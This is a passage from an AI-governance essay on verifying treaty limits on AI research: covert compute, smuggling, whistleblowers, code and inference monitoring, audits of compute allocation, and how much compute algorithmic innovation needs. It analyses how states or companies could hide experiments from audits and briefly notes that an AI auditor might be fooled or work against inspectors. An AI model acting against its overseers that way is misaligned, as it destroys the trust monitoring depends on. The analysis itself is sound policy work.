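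Another critic in that discussion expects regulators to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. Officials would spend months arguing about whether a change in training data improved a model's capability or only made it more pleasant to use, and other companies would copy the change in the meantime. If training efficiency would otherwise triple each year, halving that rate on a logarithmic scale would still multiply efficiency by 200 in a little under ten years. The covert project's 500,000 H100-equivalents could then do as much training as all 100 million research chips could at the start. The open projects would still be far ahead, but their lead would do little to reassure a government that fears a particular dangerous capability and not just falling behind.

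Alexander acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, agreements between governments that distrust each other become impossible, "because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers." He expects the parties to have a few decades before this becomes pressing. That estimate is plausible only if the rules keep algorithmic progress well below its recent pace.

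### Whether the chip count would hold

The 98.5% figure is for a competent future search, and present records are much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound of a million untraced chips is about 5% of the current stock, more than three times the share that Plan A leaves untraced. If one government held 5% of the scenario's chips in 2029, it would have 10 million H100-equivalents. With α at 0.5, it could do a year's work in about three years.

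Smuggling also continues. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi, who works for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under scrutiny in the United States. This is some evidence that investigators can reconstruct such routes from paperwork. But this work came after years of trade, and a treaty body would have to find the chips before a covert project had used them.

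Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which is more than the scenario gives its covert project. That project is weak mainly because the rest of the world adds so many chips before 2029. China could also start diverting chips more than a year before the deal, especially if negotiations dragged on in public.

Phones and personal computers would not be counted. *AI 2040* estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) explains. That essay adds that the largest successful decentralized training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and that it used AI chips. No government could secretly use 5% of the world's phones and personal computers. This makes hidden training runs less of a concern,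 but it doesn't rule out small experiments on ordinary machines.

A larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't cover chips inspectors already know about. Under Plan A, companies keep adding declared chips during the 2030s while the rules restrict the research those chips can be used for. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this makes a sudden breakout more dangerous, since more and more companies and countries would have the compute and software for one. A project that secretly automated its own research at that point "could have superintelligence within a week." A company with only 5% of the open projects' research compute in 2029 would have 5 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the scenario's covert project. Lack of compute would not restrain such a company, so the parties would have to rely on inspectors inside the declared facility to notice what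 its chips were doing.

### If ideas set the pace

All these delays shrink if progress depends mostly on having the right idea. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion argues that researchers will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The participant wants governments to restrict what researchers tell one another, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's requirement to publish.

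The human brain is one reason to take the possibility seriously. By a common rough estimate, it performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one H100. If AI could use chips that efficiently, the scenario's covert project would have enough chips to run half a million systems comparable to a human brain. Nobody knows how to build such systems, and the estimate is very uncertain.

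Supporters of Plan A reply that most algorithmic progress so far has depended on scale, so a project with few chips would be unlikely to make such a discovery first. The evidence for this is mixed. The danger under Plan A is also greater than the covert project's own odds of a discovery suggest, because any open project that made the breakthrough would have to publish it, and the covert project could then use it.

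### When the frontier stands still

The argument that a covert project would fall behind open ones holds only if the open projects keep advancing. Under a full halt, even slow progress would bring a covert project closer to a decisive lead.

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain an advantage under a halt. It was replying to a critic who would rather dismantle the chip supply chain than let AI advance under supervision. In its example, the covert project makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient between 2030 and 2040, so its 100,000 chips could eventually do training that would have taken 1 to 10 million chips in 2030. This requires efficiency to improve by only 26% to 58% a year, compared with 200% for a threefold annual gain. By 2040 the project is a few years from fully automating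 AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years later.

The critic thought that such a project would fail for practical reasons. The critic understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and nobody could buy replacements after a halt. The project could set aside spares, but only by running fewer chips at a time. The critic also put the chance that spies would uncover the project at over 70%, and expected that governments would bomb it, having just destroyed their own chipmaking machines. These are guesses, and the critic gave no data for the five-year figure. The AI Futures Project has tried to model the case and does not find the outcome obvious.

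The same problem faces the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to halt AI progress. Part of MIRI's reply to the objection that states would cheat concerns their motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would see no benefit in winning a secret race and would have a strong reason to expose anyone else running one. MIRI does not expect every government to be persuaded. The draft treaty is designed for parties that distrust each other, and it does not rely on motive alone.

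The appeal to motive is persuasive about the last step, building superintelligence, but weaker about the steps before it. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that governments that fear AI will set a lower ceiling, but each can still gain an advantage by going somewhat above it. A different participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. That may be true, but the temptation to cheat is considerable under the Scher draft, whose cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of models already in public use. A cheating government could make years of useful progress before it reached anything its leaders were afraid to build.

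## The case for checking people, code and compute budgets

Inspectors who cannot find a building can still look for other evidence of forbidden research. Researchers know what they are working on, their code shows it, and a company can log what each of its chips does. People who think states could verify a research limit rely on this kind of evidence.

Scher sorts 28 possible mechanisms by target. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organizations, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping capable AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading. Seventeen of the 28 therefore work only on organizations or chips that inspectors already know about. Scher also ranks the mechanisms within each group by priority, informally weighing effectiveness against cost, loss of privacy and difficulty.

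### Witnesses and intelligence

Whistleblowers come first on the list of ways to detect covert projects, followed by intelligence gathering. A treaty body would open secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects and could pay for information. Scher's model is an American program that gives people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret project run by one's own government is far riskier than reporting to a government that wants to catch the offenders, so Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year because neither needs new technology.

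Intelligence agencies would monitor the communications of known researchers and organizations and search financial records for chip rentals and hiring. To find a project nobody suspects, they would first have to work out who might be running one. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have explicitly allowed this sort of surveillance and forbidden the parties to obstruct it.

Searching researchers' computers could confirm a suspicion. Research is difficult enough that most researchers write down their ideas and results, so a search would often find records of the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, and lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another party's territory, with no right of refusal. This is good evidence that states will sign such a clause, but no party has ever demanded one of these inspections, so the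 precedent gives little reason to expect that states would use it.

These checks are easier if few people have the skills to advance the field. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands do. The count ranges from a few thousand for technical staff at leading companies to tens of millions for all software engineers. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut frontier research effort to about 1–10% of its previous level, because most companies and people obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. Scher calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If 20,000 people do the relevant work today, the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 would remain.

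The estimate is more plausible for companies and universities than for governments. The threat of prison deters researchers whose government enforces the ban, but it does little to deter those whose government employs them to do the banned work. A state project could also be well funded and recruit the best researchers, so 200 people working for a state could matter more than 2,000 scattered enthusiasts.

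### Reading code and monitoring inference

Scher thinks automated methods would work best for declared organizations. An AI system would read all of a company's research and production code, and perhaps its experiment logs and internal documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a program, so inspectors would not need to see the company's other secrets.

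A second set of AI classifiers would scan model inputs and outputs during inference for signs of AI systems working through research ideas or writing code for experiments. Many companies already screen inference for prohibited uses such as help with weapons. Scher expects that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Inspectors could also review declared training runs for unfamiliar methods.

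The weak point of automated review is the AI system doing it, because inspectors would need to know that it ran every time it should have and that it was competent, hard to fool and not working against them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of tools that let an AI system examine sensitive data and release only a harmless result as medium, and estimates that they would take one to four years to develop.

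Human inspectors could fill part of the gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies have nothing so permanent, but METR's review of Anthropic came fairly close. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the principles for legislation Amodei proposed in November include embedded evaluators "with employee-like access". Unlike METR, treaty inspectors would need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

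The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might together be enough to verify how an American company uses its compute. The group would still prefer auditors who can move around the company like privileged employees. Witnesses are more useful at such a company than in a state's own secret program, because employees can report to a government that is not part of the violation.

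### A limit on the share of compute

Neither Türk nor Brakel gives a number for how much self-improvement is too much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a measure that an auditor could check, the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research. This is work that makes the company's models more capable, including experiments on algorithms and data, the training of better models, and inference by AI systems that help with either.

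The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the chip-hours used, who or what started the job and, depending on the job, its code, data or model. It then converts usage on different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

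Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with a made-up company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

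The first two rows together make up the limited share, which falls from 66% to 20%. In the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They want governments to use that year to reach a more durable agreement, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

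How much such a shift slows progress depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. A fall from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. Under the simple formula used earlier for covert projects, the company would then advance at 30% of its former pace if α is 1, at 55% if α is 0.5 and at 74% if α is 0.25. Because the limit is a share of the company's total compute, it allows more research compute as the company buys chips. A company that doubled its stock every year would regain its original research compute in about 21 months.

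Supporters prefer this approach to rules that only delay training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if research continues while large training runs wait, a "software overhang" of unused improvements builds up. Other countries could steal these improvements during the wait, and progress could come in a sudden burst when regulators approve a run. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional version, in which companies would have incentives to move compute and staff away from risky automated research only after that research had passed a set threshold.

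Someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. In August the AI Futures Project thought it would be very difficult for a regulator to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two. It suggested avoiding the question by requiring a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish the results and code of that research with few exceptions. The company could still use the 25% for capabilities research, but it would bear the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit.

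The November proposal does require a classification, and Westover and Sheffield (2026) provide one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They accept that it will be imprecise and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss something that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so it hardly matters how the definition classifies them. Ignoring these activities is sensible if the aim is to slow a company down, but Barnett's finding about small experiments means that they include much of what a ban would have to stop.

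### Slowing research and banning it

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to game it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) similarly argues that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but seem fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under pressure to game the audit, but no auditor has yet shown that this target is achievable.

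A leading developer could realistically have one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million at the end of 2025. If the auditor's error is 6% of all the company's compute, it could cover 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 7,500 servers of eight chips. At 40% utilization, those servers could run about 210,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in 100 days. Even if the error were 6% of a research budget that is 20% of the total, it would cover 12,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,500 servers.

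The same error does little harm to a slowdown. If the company reports 20% but actually uses 26%, it has still cut its research compute by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.3. The error becomes serious as the permitted share approaches zero. Under a limit of 1%, a company that used 7% would be using seven times its permitted share, and the auditor might not notice.

The random sample of 30 projects is also good at detecting large violations but poor at detecting small ones. Suppose capabilities work takes up a tenth of the compute the company labeled as other research, and anyone who read a description of that work would recognize it. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions would reveal it is 96%. A project that used a single server would be much harder to catch. If other research uses 11% of the million chips, as in the example, the server accounts for 8 of 110,000 chips. Even if the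 project ran all year and the company drew a new sample every two weeks, the chance that the project would appear in any of the samples is between 5% and 6%.

Such an audit can therefore show that a company's overall research has slowed, but not that a particular experiment didn't happen. Whether that is enough depends on the agreement's purpose. A state that wants time to prepare for more capable AI can tolerate some undetected experiments. But the Scher draft bans certain research outright, partly to prevent a single discovery that makes training far cheaper, and an audit with a 6% error could easily miss the work behind such a discovery.

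The developer's total stock of chips is probably easier to check than how it uses them. Lifland divides the auditor's job into confirming that the compute it can see is used as claimed and confirming that there is no other compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An auditor could compare the total the developer reports with the cloud companies' bills, which the developer doesn't control.

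Audits of the leading developers would nonetheless cover only part of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the three companies had less than a quarter of the total. Google and Meta held large amounts of the rest, but much of it belonged to organizations that nobody currently proposes to audit. An agreement that restricted research everywhere would also need some check on those chips.

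### Audits between rival governments

Dean and Larsen have in mind companies that answer to a regulator, and they want false disclosures to carry real legal liability. Under a treaty, the disclosures would have to convince a rival government, which may suspect the regulator of helping the company cheat.

Experts disagree about how soon the verification tools will be ready. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more cautious, and predicts that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The scheme it describes would require special-purpose hardware in those data centers, and a separate data center that both sides trust, where they could run checks without exposing secrets.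 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, compares verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and finds that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

These estimates differ less than they seem to, because verifying an allocation is much easier when the company cooperates than when a state is trying to deceive. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would suffice inside the United States. To check a state, which can tamper with its own data centers, the project wants hardware such as devices that monitor the network connections between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also doubts that rivals could rely on aggregate figures alone, such as the split between training and inference.

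Until such hardware exists, governments could fall back on cruder rules. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to close their data centers and check on each other with inspectors, satellites and similar means. With better tools, they could switch the data centers back on. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that countries that signed an agreement without preparation might have to turn off most of their AI chips for a time. It is fairly easy to confirm that a data center is off and therefore doing no research, but a shutdown also prevents every other use of the data center.

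### When AI systems do the research

Automation weakens the evidence from human witnesses, because a project that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might report it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would then have a 13% chance of going a year without a report, while one with 20 people would have an 82% chance. The 1% figure is invented for illustration. The true effect could be larger, because a government would pick its 20 most loyal people.

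Some witnesses would remain even if AI systems did all the research, because people would still have to buy, install and maintain the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have domestic authorities interview technicians who specialize in data center construction in order to find undeclared chips. These technicians may not know what a building's chips do, but they may know that the building exists, which matters more when the facility is hidden. A single server in an ordinary office doesn't require such specialists, so these interviews could miss it.

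Automation could improve the evidence available from declared organizations. A person can work out an idea without leaving a record, but an AI system in a declared data center does it through inference, and the company can log everything the system reads and writes. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people. Using AI systems as auditors would also help keep a company's information confidential, since the company could wipe an auditor's memory after it reported its conclusion.

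Inspectors could also check which AI systems do the research, which is simpler than judging the content of each experiment. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by the group's Lifland and Dean, rates a cap on research compute as about as good as this kind of deployment lag or slightly better, and treats combining the two as ideal. According to Lifland, auditors verifying a lag must establish that no internal job runs a restricted model and that they know about all the company's compute.

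A hidden project would escape all of these checks. Its operators decide what to log. Copies of a capable model are easy to make and much harder to detect than human researchers, and some smaller models run on consumer hardware. Scher would try to keep the most capable models from spreading but doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. A state that stole such a model would need only some undeclared chips to run it.

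In declared organizations, these methods remove much of the difference in difficulty between verifying limits on software-only acceleration and verifying caps on training runs. Inspectors with access to logs, code and staff could verify a large slowdown in research, though not a complete ban, and they would need much of the same access to enforce a training-run cap. In hidden projects, limits on software-only acceleration remain much harder to verify, because the best evidence would come from people, and a covert project will need fewer of them as AI systems take over the work.

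## How much compute it takes to find and prove a better algorithm

Failing to detect a hidden server does little harm if nobody can use it to discover anything important. The main empirical dispute about research limits is whether anybody can. Researchers may need only small experiments to find a better algorithm, but they then have to prove that it still works in a model large enough to matter, which may take far more compute.

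### What 36 innovations used

The claim that a single server is often enough comes from Peter Barnett's study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best openly available models when they came out. Their developers had described the training in detail. From the reports on these models and three predecessors, Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The list covers only methods the developers used or cited as inspiration.

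For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper and added up the estimates. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where possible, because some innovations need many chips for a very short time. The table gives six examples and how long each would take on one server with eight H100s at 40% utilization.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Time on eight H100s |
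|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| AdamW (2017) | Rule for adjusting the weights | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 | 1.5 hours |
| ZeRO (2019) | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | 50 | Needs more chips |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster computation of a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2.2 days |
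| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance between model size and amount of data | 1.1 × 10^23 | Not reported | About a year |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported | 3.8 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so the inventors could run a few steps and measure the speed, without training a whole model to check that it was equally good. Some of these short tests still needed a lot of hardware. The test of one method for dividing training among many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

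A cap on total FLOP at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that "compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", and expects the same of American export controls on chips. The calculation may overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers could find ways to use less compute or run their chips for longer. Barnett infers that governments would need other tools too, such as laws, not that algorithmic progress is unmanageable.

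The figures support the claim about small experiments, with some qualifications. Eighteen of the 36 innovations used 10^21 FLOP or less, which a server with eight H100s can complete in under four days. But six of those 18 used more than eight H100s' worth of chips at once, so a single server could have handled only 12, a third of the list, in that time.

The hardware figures are also incomplete, because Barnett could establish them for only 23 innovations. Of these, 14 fit within the capacity of eight H100s. Of the 13 innovations without hardware figures, ten used more than 10^22 FLOP, and their inventors probably had larger clusters. The claim that half of recent innovations fit on one server is therefore most reliable for the older, less compute-intensive half of the list.

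None of the 36 discoveries would have exceeded the compute cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The one that used the most compute took less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP over all its experiments, and the cap is 10^24 FLOP for a single run. Twenty-four each used less than 10^22 FLOP in total, below the draft's threshold for monitoring. If the treaty had been in force, only its ban on research would have restricted these discoveries.

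### Whether the requirements are rising

Experiments have become larger. Barnett found that total FLOP grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that used a measurable number of FLOP. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). The compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

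The eight innovations from 2024, the newest on the list, differ considerably from the average. Their median is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take one server more than 14 months. Only one of the eight, a method for spreading work evenly among the parts of a model, would take that server as little as ten days. But a hundred H100s could do the median amount of compute in five weeks, and a facility of that size needs only ordinary air conditioning.

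If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 10^24 FLOP and the capacity of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at these levels might then slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the levels used to train leading models in 2025. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would still be too small for satellites to find, but a good chip register might reveal it.

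The trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Total FLOP rises with the hardware researchers had, as one would expect if people with more chips run bigger experiments just because they can. A hidden team with eight chips would have a strong reason to use compute more sparingly, but it is unclear how much of the growth in compute use it could avoid.

### What the count leaves out

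The biggest omission from Barnett's totals is failed experiments. Researchers usually publish the version that worked and perhaps a few comparisons, but not the months of attempts before it. They therefore used at least as much compute as Barnett's totals, though they may have needed less. If an innovation took 10^21 FLOP in its final form and the team also ran ten failed experiments of the same size, a single server would take 40 days for all the runs, instead of four for the final one. With a hundred failures, it would take a year.

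Nobody has published the true ratio, but leading companies clearly run many experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into training that did not directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar. Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if a few servers gave the same results, although competition may push them to spend a lot for small gains in speed.

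The count also covers only the first paper on each method, so it leaves out the compute later used to prove that the method works at full scale. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a missing passage, took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in the original work, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10^22 to test it. Multi-token prediction took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the original work, and DeepSeek's version took another 1.7 × 10^23. In these two cases, the follow-up used about 1.3 and 0.4 times as much compute as the original research.

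Other omissions matter less for verification, or could bias the result in either direction. Barnett doesn't count the compute behind the earlier work each paper builds on, but a hidden project can read that work for free as long as people publish it. The study also leaves out the many methods that companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, which may need larger experiments than the published ones. Nor does it cover post-training, when developers later teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training when Barnett wrote, but its share has been growing.

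Some papers give too little detail for a good estimate, and companies may have reasons not to disclose their hardware. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, so the list probably overstates China's share. Every innovation also counts as one, whether it doubled training efficiency or raised it by 1%, so half of the innovations could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

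Barnett also studied researchers who had plenty of compute. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller tests, give up sooner on unpromising ones, and look for methods that suit small budgets. The study therefore shows that researchers can test many good ideas on one server, but not that a team with only one server would have found them.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A small experiment can also give the wrong answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

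Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for methods they had not tested, such as better data, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

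Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. They extrapolate this ratio to about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and estimate that moving from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 levels. The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of compute used.

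The other large gain of this kind came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but two years later the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together. By 2023, this correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the correction and the transformer together make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. In contrast, removing the transformer's post-2017 improvements hardly changed how quickly it improved with scale.

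Kaplan's error is also an example of small experiments misleading the people who ran them. Later researchers traced it partly to the small size of the models, and also to mistakes in counting parameters and in the training schedule. It is unclear how many developers followed the faulty rule, but any who did would have wasted more compute as their models grew.

Suppose a new method is as efficient as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a test at 10^17 FLOP, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one, so a team that runs only that test will probably reject it. At 10^24 FLOP, it would have been 64 times as efficient as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can prevent researchers from discovering such gains as well as from using them.

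A hidden team could reduce this risk by testing at several small sizes and extrapolating. In the example, testing both methods at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP would take a single server about 12 minutes and reveal the trend. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, their largest runs used around 10^18 FLOP, while their LSTM runs used less than 10^17. They found the most important scale-dependent innovation of the period with runs that would each take an eight-chip server a few minutes.

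Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won and where to look. A team with hundreds of untested ideas would see many misleading trends and also have to tune each method at each size. Gundlach and colleagues found this tuning difficult even for well-known methods, and they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could change the size of the gap.

Of the two main innovations, the transformer gave the larger gain but took far less compute to discover. In Barnett's data, the whole original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. These small experiments were enough to show that the transformer was good, but not how much its lead would grow. The Chinchilla study took 2,600 times as much compute because it examined how models behave as they get larger.

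### What scale-dependence means for a cap

If most gains depend on scale, a training-run cap slows algorithmic progress by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 at small scale. At 1.5 times a year, efficiency rises by a factor of 3.4 over three years, compared with 27 at the threefold annual rate used for the Scher draft. It would then take almost nine years, instead of a little over three, before a capability that needs 290 chips today needed only eight.

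This would let the parties to an agreement lower their thresholds more slowly, and a hidden project would gain less from any method it found or copied. But a project that left the agreement and trained at a much larger scale would get the full benefit at once, including gains that nobody could measure under the cap.

The estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of compute, and the relationship could change over that range. The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. It stops in 2023, before most of the progress in reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

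Data may explain much of what is missing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that size, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

These experiments took very little compute. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes eight H100s about 52 minutes. Patel and Han also tested all 49 combinations of design and data at about a third of that size, and one server could repeat those 49 runs in 13 hours. If better data is the main source of progress, a hidden team can test a new way of filtering text overnight.

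The gains from better data may also depend on scale, though. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection may matter less for larger models, which have room to absorb lower-quality text. They measured a joint gain of only 1.57x a year, about half the usual estimate of 3x, and expect their runs were too small to show many of the benefits of newer designs. Epoch AI thinks both better data and scale-dependence are important. It notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does.

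### Whether labor can replace compute

Economists approach the question from another direction. They ask whether a laboratory that is short of chips can make up for it with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is the labor of people or AI systems, and γ sets the relative weight of the two inputs. The exponent depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can replace compute with labor fairly easily. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, and adding more labor eventually achieves almost nothing. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

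The table shows a hidden project's research effort relative to an open project's, calculated from the formula with γ at 0.5. The hidden project has 1% of the open project's compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Same labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 25 times as much |
| 1 | 10% | The same |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |

If σ is 2, a hidden project with many capable AI researchers could overtake the open one despite its shortage of chips. If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers could lift the project above 2%. The table leaves out the chips the project would need to run its AI researchers.

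Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much research compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies use 2% more research compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, then σ is 2. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took employee numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of compute from chip rental rates.

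Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute. They then assumed instead that the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to a leading model, calculated by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. Each such experiment takes more compute as leading models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace these experiments at all.

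The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The assumption also conflicts with the newer estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments. That is a ratio of nine to one in favor of research, compared with one to three in Whitfill and Wu's data. The ratios differ by a factor of 27 for the same company and year, presumably because the two sources use different definitions of which training counts as research.

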